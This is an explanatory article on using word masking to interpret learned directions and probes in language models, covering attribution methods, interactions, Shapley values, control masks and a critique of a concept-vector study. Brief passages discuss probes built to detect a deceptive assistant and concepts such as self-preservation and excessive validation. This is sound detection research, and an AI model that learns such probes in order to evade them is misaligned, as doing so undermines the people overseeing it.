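# Masking words to find out what a learned direction in a language model detects

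## What a learned direction is and how masking is used to interpret it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can find directions in the space of these numbers along which some property of the text seems to vary, such as how angry a character is or whether a speaker is lying. Projecting the model's numbers onto such a direction gives a score, so the direction can serve as a detector, with a high score taken as a sign that the property is present. But the direction may respond to something other than the intended property. One found by comparing deceptive with honest texts may track deception, but it may also track guilt, or a few words that deceptive texts happen to contain. Researchers can investigate this by masking, which means hiding a word, running the text through the model again and checking whether the score falls.

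### Tokens, layers and activations

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so hiding one word may mean hiding several tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which can be split into two tokens, "sp" and "ending". The model looks up an embedding for every token, a vector that often has several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model popular in this research, has 32 layers.

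Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms that information. Both add their results to the token's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this running total as the residual stream. "Activation" generally means the numbers inside a model at some point in its computation. In work on directions, it usually means one token's residual-stream vector after one layer, written h.

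In models that generate text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Hiding a word can therefore change the activation at its own position and at any later position, but not at earlier ones.

### Where directions come from

A learned direction is a vector v, with as many numbers as h, that researchers find from data and use as a measuring line for some property. The plainest recipe is the difference in means. Collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

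v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two groups share cancels out. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this method for deception. They took 306 true facts, cut the last five words off each, and used the unfinished facts as the start of an assistant's reply. Each fact appeared twice, once under an instruction that calls the assistant honest and once under one that calls it deceptive. They took activations only from the unfinished fact, because the instruction contains the label and a detector could succeed just by detecting the word "deceptive".

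Few data sets contain two groups that differ only in the property. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of how to construct such contrasts, notes that the groups often also differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing, and that the direction it extracts from them may encode those differences. All of these differences enter the averages along with the property.

A second method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which finds a boundary between labelled examples, and v is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Because the boundary also depends on how the examples scatter around their averages, this method generally gives a different vector from the difference in means, even on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes situations,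 logistic regression was better at detection, while the difference in means was better for steering (adding the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour). For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. A masking result for one "deception direction" may therefore not hold for another, even if both came from the same texts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels at all. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

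f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error and also pushes most entries of f towards zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and f has many more entries than h. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder column that determines when the feature becomes active and a decoder row that the active feature adds to the residual stream. Nobody chose the feature's concept beforehand, so its name is a guess based on the texts that activate it.

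### From a direction to a score

For a text x, the score is the dot product of the direction and the activation:

s(x) = v · h(x)

The computer multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, separate this quantity, which belongs to one prompt and one token position, from a probe's accuracy, which belongs to a whole data set. Masking works on the former. Many researchers prefer the cosine, which divides out the lengths of both vectors:

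cos(v, h(x)) = v · h(x) / (‖v‖ ‖h(x)‖)

The cosine similarity between an activation and a learned direction ranges from −1 to 1. Choosing between cosine similarity and the dot product matters for masking, because hiding a word may shorten an activation without changing its direction. The dot product then shrinks while the cosine stays the same.

SAE features also have a threshold, below which their value is zero. A small change in the text can therefore take a feature to zero, while a large change can have no effect on a feature that was already at zero. Some SAEs keep only the k largest values at each token, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, so a feature can drop to zero only because others have increased.

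A text has one activation per token at every layer, so scoring the whole text requires pooling across tokens. The simplest rule uses only the last token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes several others, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the highest average within a moving window, and weighted sums whose weights come from the scores or from training. Averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the per-token scores if the score is a plain dot product, but not if it is a cosine.

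How much a single word can change a text's score depends on how the token scores are pooled. If a word raises the score by 2 at its own position and nowhere else, it adds 0.01 to the mean of a 200-token text. Under the maximum, the same word matters a great deal if its position has the highest score and not at all if another position does. In practice, a word usually affects the scores at other positions too. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how token scores in stories relate to the words around them. The correlation between a token's score and how far the current word leans towards one side of the concept was 0.36 near the first layer and fell to 0.075 by the output. The correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 in block 22. By the middle of the network, then, a token's score reflects the preceding text more than the token itself.

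A direction may also work better with one pooling rule than another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, for directions fitted at the last token, taking the maximum over all tokens worsened detection in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a random text with the property outscores a random text without it; 0.5 is chance.) Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used mean pooling in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. They assembled paragraphs with a known number of sentences about a concept, and a probe's mean-pooled score tracked that number better than their alternative concept vectors did.

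### Ways to hide a word

Masking attribution takes the difference between two scores as the contribution of a word w:

a(w) = s(x) − s(x with w masked)

Miglani and colleagues call the general method feature ablation. It is most often applied to the probability of the model's next word, but work on directions applies it to the direction's score instead. If a sentence scores 0.30, and the score falls to 0.12 when "sorry" is masked, the attribution of "sorry" is the difference, 0.18.

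"Hidden" can mean several things. The table shows six, for the word "sorry" in "She said sorry and left".

| Method | What the model processes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | She said and left | Later words move forward |
| Mask symbol | She said ▢ and left | A symbol foreign to ordinary prose appears |
| Zeroed embedding | The same sentence, with zeros as the vector for "sorry" | The vector matches no word |
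| Generic filler | She said thing and left | The grammar may break |
| Random word | She said copper and left | An unrelated meaning comes in |
| Infilled word | She said goodbye and left | A plausible new meaning comes in |

Deleting a word shifts token positions and forces the tokenizer to split the text again, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks attention to the hidden token, which leaves the text unchanged. Other methods replace the word. Scherbakov and colleagues drew replacements at random from ten bland nouns, so "survival" might become "place". Random words can be more or less disruptive, and *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) tried replacements from the same part of speech and from others. Infilling uses replacements that are likely in that spot according to a language model, and *The Out-of-Distribution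 Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) includes a version that averages over many of them. Most of these edits produce text unlike the model's training data, and that difference can itself change a score.

Hiding words one at a time also misses redundancy. In "I am sorry, I apologise", either expression alone may keep the score high, so both get an attribution near zero even though the score depends on them together. Miglani and colleagues let users group related words and mask them together, which helps when the user knows which words to group.

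### Masking the text, or masking what the direction came from

Masking can refer to two different experiments. In a fixed-direction experiment, the researcher keeps v the same and compares v · h(x) for the original text and the masked text. The difference shows how much the masked words affect this detector's output on this text. In a re-extraction experiment, the researcher masks words in all the texts used to compute v, computes a new direction v′ from the masked texts, and reports the cosine between v and v′. Scherbakov and colleagues did this with their concept stories, replacing the 30 words most distinctive of each side. This tests whether the extraction method produces roughly the same direction without those words.

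Masking words before scoring a text and masking them before recomputing the direction can give different results without contradiction. Suppose that stories about admitting an error contain both "sorry" and "my fault". The original direction, v, may score a text much lower once "sorry" is masked. Yet recomputing the direction with "sorry" masked in every story may give a v′ that is nearly the same as v, because "my fault" still shifts the averages in the same way. A cosine close to 1 between v and v′ is therefore no evidence that v ignores the masked words.

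*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was an early automated use of word removal and substitution. It belongs with the fixed-direction experiments because it studied neurons, single units in a feed-forward block whose input weights are fixed once training ends. The method started from the 20 training texts that activated each neuron most. It cut each text down to the shortest stretch that kept at least half of the activation, then replaced the remaining tokens one by one with a padding token to see which mattered. For each token that mattered, the small language model DistilBERT generated substitutes, and the program kept every substitute that preserved half of the activation. (A shorter version from the month before, *N2G* (2023), used BERT.) The surviving patterns formed a graph that could predict when the neuron would fire.

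The predictions were decent in the first layer of a six-layer model, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.68, but the score fell to 0.37 by the last layer. Neurons there depended on longer contexts and responded to more abstract patterns, which lists of exact tokens capture badly. Neuron to Graph is now an older method, but later work has reused parts of it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied an improved version to SAE features, and *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) still uses it to collect patterns.

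### From a lower score to a meaning

Researchers who mask words usually want to know what a direction detects. Inferring this from a fall in the score takes three steps.

1. *The score fell, so the word affected the score.* This breaks if hiding any other word would have lowered the score just as much.
2. *The word affected the score, so its meaning did.* This breaks if the score depended on something else that disappeared with the word, such as its spelling, its grammatical role or its place in the sentence.
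3. *The meaning affected the score, so the direction detects that meaning.* This breaks if the word merely tends to accompany whatever the direction detects, or is one of many unrelated things that raise the score.

Damaging a text can change the scores of detectors unrelated to the damaged words. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to a growing share of the words in GPT-2's input, and SAE features for unrelated concepts became active in layer 6. The usual precaution is a control mask, which hides comparison words in the same way to show how much the score changes.

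Published work disagrees about whether replacing a word with a mask symbol removes its meaning without side effects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask symbol on the grounds that it removes a word's semantic contribution and introduces no artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts this only for models trained to fill in masked tokens. Ordinary left-to-right models never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The second position is more convincing, because a symbol the model never learned to read as missing information may have any effect on it.

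It is hardest to show that a direction detects a concept's meaning, because texts about a concept also share a vocabulary. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much vocabulary alone can explain, using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, averaged over each text. The texts were stories about twelve emotions, written under a rule against using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Difference-in-means directions on these averages still separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and picked the right one of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, against 8 percent for a uniform guess. In a collection of human-written comments, discarding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered AUROC by about one point. So a direction that still works without the obvious word may be tracking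 other words that tend to appear with it. Language models did better than the static vectors on several of the tests, and Barenholtz does not conclude that the models represent only vocabulary. Barenholtz expects better evidence about them to come from cases where one quantity in a scenario changes but the wording stays almost the same, because the averaged word vectors then barely change.

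## A worked example: different detectors with the same masking result

Detectors of very different things can show the same fall in score when a word is masked. Suppose a researcher masks "apologised" in "She apologised for the mistake", and a detector's score falls from 1 to 0. The obvious explanation is that the detector responds to people admitting fault, but it could respond to something else. The example below is invented, including its numbers, so we know what each detector responds to.

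### Three detectors and one masked word

- The word detector gives 1 if the text contains "apologised", and 0 otherwise.
- The fault detector gives 1 if someone in the text admits fault, in any words.
- The fluency detector gives 1 if the text is ordinary, grammatical English.

Replacing "apologised" with the generic filler "thing" produces "She thing for the mistake". The sentence no longer contains the word, describes an admission, or is grammatical English. All three detectors' scores fall from 1 to 0, so "apologised" has an attribution of 1 for each. The detectors can be distinguished by their scores on other sentences.

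| Text | Word detector | Fault detector | Fluency detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| She apologised for the mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She thing for the mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She said that the mistake was hers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| He never apologised for the mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The train leaves at noon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paraphrase, "She said that the mistake was hers", separates the word detector from the other two. "He never apologised for the mistake" singles out the fault detector, because it contains the word but no admission, and the sentence about the train singles out the fluency detector. Any two of these sentences are enough to separate all three detectors, but one is not, because each detector can only give it a 0 or a 1.

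Masking more words in the original sentence would not replace the paraphrase. The sentence has five words, so there are 32 ways to mask all, some or none of them, and no resulting version expresses an admission of fault in different words. A better replacement helps a little, because it separates the fluency detector from the other two. "She paid for the mistake" is good English, so the fluency detector stays at 1, but the word detector and the fault detector both still fall to 0.

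A real direction could also respond to several properties at once. Suppose its score is 0.5 for the word, plus 0.3 for an admission of fault, plus 0.2 for fluency. This score falls from 1 to 0 when "thing" replaces "apologised", as does every other weighted average of the three detectors. The weights can be worked out from the extra sentences. The train sentence scores 0.2, which is the weight of fluency. The paraphrase scores 0.5 and "He never apologised for the mistake" scores 0.7, so subtracting 0.2 for fluency from each gives 0.3 for the admission and 0.5 for the word. The calculation is this easy only because the three properties add up without affecting one another.

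### Two cues that affect the score together

Masking attribution with one word hidden at a time is usually called leave-one-out attribution, written aᵢ for word i. It can mislead when the effect of one word depends on another. In the sentence "Sorry, that was my fault", for example, we can treat "sorry" and "my fault" as two cues. The table shows how much the score falls for three more invented detectors, each of which scores the full sentence 1 and scores it 0 when both cues are missing.

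| Detector | "Sorry" masked | "My fault" masked | Both masked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both cues must be present | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Each cue adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Masking both cues always lowers the score by 1, but the single falls add up to 0, 2 and 1. The interaction term in the last column measures the mismatch, with the brackets naming the cues still visible:

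I = s(both) − s(only "sorry") − s(only "my fault") + s(neither)

For the either-cue detector this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the both-cues detector it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative value means that the cues are at least partly redundant, while a positive value means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The fall from masking both cues equals a₁ + a₂ − I.

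This kind of redundancy is an old problem for methods that change one input at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays level. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so methods based on very small changes miss both inputs too.

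Cues that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves "Her acting ▢ fails to impress", and the sentiment score changes from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive attribution, although the praise comes from the double negative and neither word is praise by itself.

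The interaction term extends to any set of words S. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses this formula:

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) s(x_T), summed over every subset T of S

Here x_T is the text with only the words in T visible, whereas the two-cue table leaves the rest of the sentence in place. An example of an interaction is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, which needs both words to have that meaning. The score of any masked version of the text equals the score of the fully masked text plus the interactions whose words are all visible. This follows from how the formula defines the interactions, so it is true of every possible detector, even one that responds only to broken English. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the interactions reflect meaning.

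Testing every combination is impractical because a 200-word text has 19,900 pairs, before counting larger groups. Kang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing the masks with an error-correcting code, which lets them recover the important interactions in inputs with about 1,000 parts. The assumption has some support. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced the models' scores with little error.

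However, an individual interaction found under one wording may not hold under another that means the same thing. In the same work, the test question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding prompt barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size.

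Interactions also make it hard to compare detectors by how much masking lowers their scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compare two toy models with four inputs. In both, one pair of inputs is worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. One model adds a pair's value to its score if either input is present, while the other requires both. The test hides the inputs one after another and averages the fall from the original score over the four steps. Depending on the order, the average lies between 0.325 and 0.6 for the either-input model, and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the both-inputs model. The ranges do not overlap, although the models use the same inputs and weights. A larger average fall may therefore mean only that a detector requires its cues together.

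### What Shapley averaging repairs

A common response to interactions is to use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In masking, the procedure starts with every word hidden and reveals the words one at a time in some order. It records how much the score rises when word i appears, and then averages this rise over all possible orders. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general definition, which for N words becomes:

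φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ [s(words before i, plus i) − s(words before i)], summed over all orders

The exact calculation requires scoring every masked version, so software such as the library described by Miglani and colleagues averages over a random sample of orders instead.

With the either-cue detector, whichever cue appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. With the both-cues detector, the cue that appears last raises the score from 0 to 1, so each cue again gets 0.5. The detector that adds 0.5 per cue gives the same result.

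Shapley averaging makes the attributions add up to the total fall, and a redundant cue no longer gets zero, but three detectors that work differently get identical values. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about two AI models with identical outputs, which both receive positive Shapley credit even though either could be removed without any loss. This happens because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, whether they reinforce or duplicate one another.

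The equal split can also hide how strongly the output responds to a change. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with independent inputs that average zero, at the point where all three equal 1. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, yet changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of changing X₁. The paper proposes giving X₂ and X₃ a single joint attribution.

Shapley values are more useful alongside leave-one-out attribution than as a replacement for it. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing an AI model for a given task, applies both methods to the system's inputs. A model's name and its description were each informative alone, but each added less when the system already had the other. Leave-one-out attribution obscured this overlap, but comparing it with Shapley values revealed it. With two cues, the comparison gives the interaction exactly, because φᵢ −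 aᵢ = −I/2. The difference is +0.5 for the either-cue detector and −0.5 for the both-cues detector. However, computing the Shapley values requires scoring all four versions of the text, so the researcher might as well report the interaction itself.

Shapley values also depend on what counts as one cue. Kumar and colleagues show that treating an exact copy of an input as a separate input can change the attributions of all the others, even if the model behaves identically on real data. Splitting a phrase into separate cues has a similar effect. Suppose a detector gives 1 for "sorry" or for the complete phrase "my fault". If the phrase is a single cue, the phrase and "sorry" each get one half. If "my" and "fault" are separate cues, "sorry" gets two thirds and the other two words get one sixth each, so "sorry" appears twice as important as the phrase even though the detector has not changed.

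Another problem is that Shapley values require much heavier masking than leave-one-out attribution. When a new word appears, about half of the words are hidden, on average across the random orders. Kumar and colleagues object that many Shapley methods depend on a model's output for combinations of inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that this output may have little to do with the model's normal behaviour. They cite earlier work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that one Shapley method uses, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

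### Subtracting the effect of damaged text

Since even a single mask leaves unusual text, the observed fall has two parts:

s(x) − s(x with marker words masked) = M + D

M is the part due to lost meaning, and D is the part due to damaged text. The experiment measures only their sum. A control mask that hides the same number of words, all unrelated to the concept, can be used to estimate D.

Suppose an invented text has a score of 1.0. Masking its marker words takes the score to 0.4, a fall of 0.6. The control mask takes it to 0.6, a fall of 0.4. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives:

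M = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

On this estimate, two thirds of the original fall came from damage. The estimate assumes that both masks do equal damage. We can't check this from the two scores, because the fall under the marker mask combines damage with the effect of losing the words' meaning. If damage from the marker mask actually caused 0.5 of the fall, M is only 0.1. If it caused 0.3, M is 0.3, and if it caused 0.6, the meaning of the marker words contributed nothing.

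Masking different words can easily do unequal damage to a text. Hiding "apologised", the main verb of its sentence, harms the grammar more than hiding "the". A word near the start of a text can affect the activations at more positions than one near the end, and a word made of several tokens may leave a larger gap. Control words with the same part of speech, a similar position and the same number of tokens make equal damage more plausible, but do not guarantee it.

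The control words must also be irrelevant to the concept. "Mistake" is a poor control for "apologised" because hiding it also removes part of what the sentence says about fault. If 0.1 of the control's fall of 0.4 came from lost meaning, the real damage was 0.3 and the correct value of M is also 0.3. Correcting by the full 0.4 would remove some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

Subtraction fails when a score reaches its lower limit. If an SAE feature starts at 0.3 and both masks take it to zero, the difference is zero however much the marker words contributed. Damage from masking can also raise a score. D is then negative, and the observed fall understates the effect of the lost meaning.

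In the first example, a control mask separates the fluency detector from the other two. Hiding "for" gives "She apologised thing the mistake". The word "apologised" is still there, and a reader can still tell that she apologised, so the word detector and the fault detector stay at 1. The fluency detector falls to 0, as it did when "apologised" was hidden. After the control's drop is subtracted, the attribution of "apologised" is 1 for the word detector, 1 for the fault detector and 0 for the fluency detector. Telling the word detector from the fault detector still requires a paraphrase, or a text that contains "apologised" without admitting fault.

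### What the impossibility theorems prove

The apology example shows that several detectors can produce the same masking result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a more general result about methods that assign credit to inputs. The result concerns using the attributions for one input to infer how the model behaves near that input, for instance whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

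A good decision rule should have a guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present (sensitivity) and a guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent (specificity). Tossing a coin gives one half for each, a total of 1. The theorem proves that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a higher total, under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
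- The method is linear, so if a model is a sum of parts, its attributions are the sums of the parts' attributions.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way between there and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Two functions of one feature show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. The function f(x) = x goes from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1. Let g rise from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then fall to 1 at the input. Its attribution is also 1. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 would raise f but lower g, and the user cannot tell from the attribution which function they have. If the model must be linear, g is impossible and the attribution reveals the slope.

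The exception for linear models doesn't help much with learned directions because, although a score is a linear function of the activation, the activation is a complicated function of the words.

The theorem covers Shapley values and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on a path from the baseline to the input. It does not directly cover leave-one-out attribution, which is not complete in general. The falls from masking one word at a time added up to 0 for the either-cue detector and 2 for the both-cues detector, although the total fall was 1 for each. But leave-one-out attribution also gave the same result for the word, fault and fluency detectors, so it did not distinguish them either.

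A later theory addresses a case closer to that of a single changed text. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could output on other inputs, beyond what the original prediction already implies. They prove that one altered input with a different label is not informative if the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth, because such a model can change its output again immediately beyond the altered input. Shapley values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and collecting any finite number of these explanations does not help. Both kinds of explanation become informative if the user knows that the tree has limited depth.

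These are worst-case results, so masking can still be useful. Günther and colleagues ask which models an explanation rules out with certainty. They leave judgements of probability, and applications to text and language models, to future work. A researcher who finds a direction from stories about apologies has good reason to consider some detectors more likely than others. This reason comes from how the direction was found and from other tests, so any conclusion from masking is only as strong as those added assumptions.

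Single-word attributions can also fail on simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for functions with just one group of correlated features, and argues that this is more surprising than a failure on complicated functions. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, such as "sorry" and "my fault" together.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it repeatedly to find out. This can do better than more complex attribution methods. For the apology detectors, the question might be whether the score stays high when someone admits fault without using the word "apologised". Scoring the paraphrase answers this for that sentence.

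## Concept vectors from stories: masked words and changed numbers

Nobody knows in advance what a direction in a real language model detects, so researchers have to weigh a masking result against other evidence. In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues masked words in the stories used to derive ten concept vectors and concluded that most of the vectors capture a concept and not only its vocabulary. Their appendices contain enough other measurements to test that conclusion, along with an experiment that changes only a number instead of masking words.

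### A thousand stories for each side of a concept

Scherbakov and colleagues made vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each concept has a named opposite, called its antagonist, such as hiding error for admitting error or cruelty for compassion. The researchers defined the contrast in a sentence or two, and a language model then invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each side. Two models did this in five languages and ten genres, with ten setups for each combination, giving 1,000 stories for each side of each concept. All two million stories cost about $500.

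The researchers computed each vector as a difference in means, using all tokens after the first 50 in each story. The two stories in a pair share their characters, genre and language, so these mostly cancel, leaving the concept and any words that tend to come with it.

With this many stories, the direction is stable: vectors from two separate halves of the collection had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. But a vector can detect a concept well with far fewer stories than it takes to make its direction stable. With only eight stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, even though two vectors from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart.

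When the researchers left one language out of the extraction, the vectors still separated the stories in that language, with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. This rules out vectors that depend on the spelling of "sorry", but the vectors could still depend on words for apologising, since every language has them.

### How well words alone separate the stories

The word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. "Admit" appears in 76 of the stories about admitting an error and 18 of those about hiding one.

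To measure how much such differences matter, Scherbakov and colleagues turned each English story into a list of TF-IDF scores, which are counts of words and two-word phrases, weighted less if the word or phrase appears in many stories. Without using a language model, they took the difference in means of these lists instead of activations, and scored new stories by projecting them onto it.

The median AUROC over the 1,036 concepts was 0.986, so the word counts almost always rank a concept story above an antagonist story. Removing the 107 most common function words, such as articles and prepositions, lowered the median only to 0.984. The hardest concepts were mostly distinctions of value whose two sides are described in similar words, such as egoism and altruism (0.719) or truthfulness and lying (0.834).

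Vocabulary also predicts how quickly a vector settles. Vectors from separate batches of stories agreed less when the word frequencies on the two sides were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 in the three models tested. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5 percent of concepts to settle in all three. We would expect this pattern if word differences supply part of the vector, although a subtle difference in meaning may also be harder to extract regardless of vocabulary.

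### Masking the 60 most distinctive words

For the masking test, the researchers chose ten concepts whose stories ranged from hard to easy to tell apart from the antagonist stories by their words. For each concept, they found the 30 words that most strongly indicated a concept story and the 30 that most strongly indicated an antagonist story. They replaced all 60 words with bland nouns throughout both sets of stories. Then they ran the masked English stories through Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer open model, and extracted a new vector. As a control, they did the same with 60 other words, drawn at random from those that appear in at least five of the 400 stories.

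The table gives the results at layer 21 and also shows the cosine for the marker words as an angle. Results at layers 18 and 24 were similar.

| Concept | AUROC from words alone | Cosine, marker words masked | Angle | Cosine, control words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.99 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.84 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.99 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 39° | 1.00 |
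| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 24° | 1.00 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11° | 1.00 |
| Excessive validation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.99 |
| Self-care | 0.99 | 0.95 | 18° | 1.00 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 1.00 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.98 |
| Legalism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 20° | 1.00 |
| AI as co-author | 1.00 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.99 |

Eight of the ten vectors turned by 11 to 20 degrees. The controls turned by at most 11 degrees, and those whose cosine rounded to 1.00 turned by less than 6 degrees.

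Masking the marker words rotated most vectors by about 20 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.94 with the originals. Putting the same stories into a different prompt format changed the vectors about as much, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B. Using stories from the other generator model changed them more, with a cosine of about 0.87. However, the vectors for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference also have a cosine of 0.94, and these concepts are closely related but different. A vector with a cosine of 0.94 to its original may therefore no longer stand for exactly the same concept.

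Much of a concept vector is also common to many concepts. In Qwen3-8B, six broad directions, the largest running roughly from bad to good, account for about two thirds of the squared length of a typical concept vector. A vector that kept only this shared part would still have a cosine of √(2/3), or 0.82, with the original. The cosine for utilitarian push is below 0.82, but those for the eight stable vectors are well above it, so these eight probably kept some of what is specific to their concepts.

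It isn't clear why the vector for utilitarian push changed so much. Word counts separate its stories less well than those of seven of the other concepts, and across the ten concepts there is no visible relation between the AUROC from words and the effect of masking. The larger angle doesn't necessarily mean that the new vector is a worse detector, as the vectors from eight stories show. Testing the masked vectors on unmasked stories would show whether it is.

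### What the high cosines leave open

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for most of the tested concepts the vector seems to capture the underlying concept "rather than only its characteristic vocabulary". The experiment shows that these vectors don't come solely from 60 conspicuous words. Supporting the broader conclusion requires knowing whether the remaining words still separate the two sides, and they probably do. Word counts separate the stories of most concepts almost perfectly, even though four out of five stories about admitting an error never contained "sorry".

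Weak cues can add up. Suppose 400 words each appear in 12 percent of concept stories and 8 percent of antagonist stories, independently of one another. None would stand out as a marker word, because the gap is only 4 percentage points, against almost 20 for "sorry". But a concept story would contain 48 of these words on average and an antagonist story 32, so counting them would give an AUROC of about 0.97. Masking 60 stronger words would leave these 400 in place. Rerunning the word-count test on the masked stories would show how well the remaining vocabulary separates them. If the AUROC were still 0.95, a vector that detected only vocabulary could also have passed the masking test.

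The control has problems too. The control mask probably changed much less text than the marker mask did, because a control word needed to appear in only five of the 400 stories and most words in any collection are rare. By contrast, "survival", one of the marker words for self-preservation, appears in 73 stories.

Matching the frequencies would not be enough, because most control words appear about equally often on both sides, so the effect of replacing them largely cancels in the subtraction. Marker words, by definition, appear more often on one side. Replacing "sorry" puts a bland noun into 39 stories about admitting an error and none about hiding one. Unless replacing the antagonist's marker words happens to balance this, the fillers become a difference between the two sides. That could change a vector's direction for reasons unrelated to lost meaning, and may explain part of the result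 for utilitarian push. A better control would replace the same number of words on each side as the marker mask does. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much the vectors depend on words, because of leftover vocabulary, or overestimate it, because of uneven fillers.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that a vector ignores the masked words in new text, and a high cosine makes a response to them more likely. Suppose adding "sorry" to a text moves its activation in a direction 60 degrees from the original vector, which raises the text's score on that vector. If the new vector is 20 degrees from the original, it is between 40 and 80 degrees from that direction, so "sorry" raises the score on the new vector too, even though none of the stories used to extract it contained the word.

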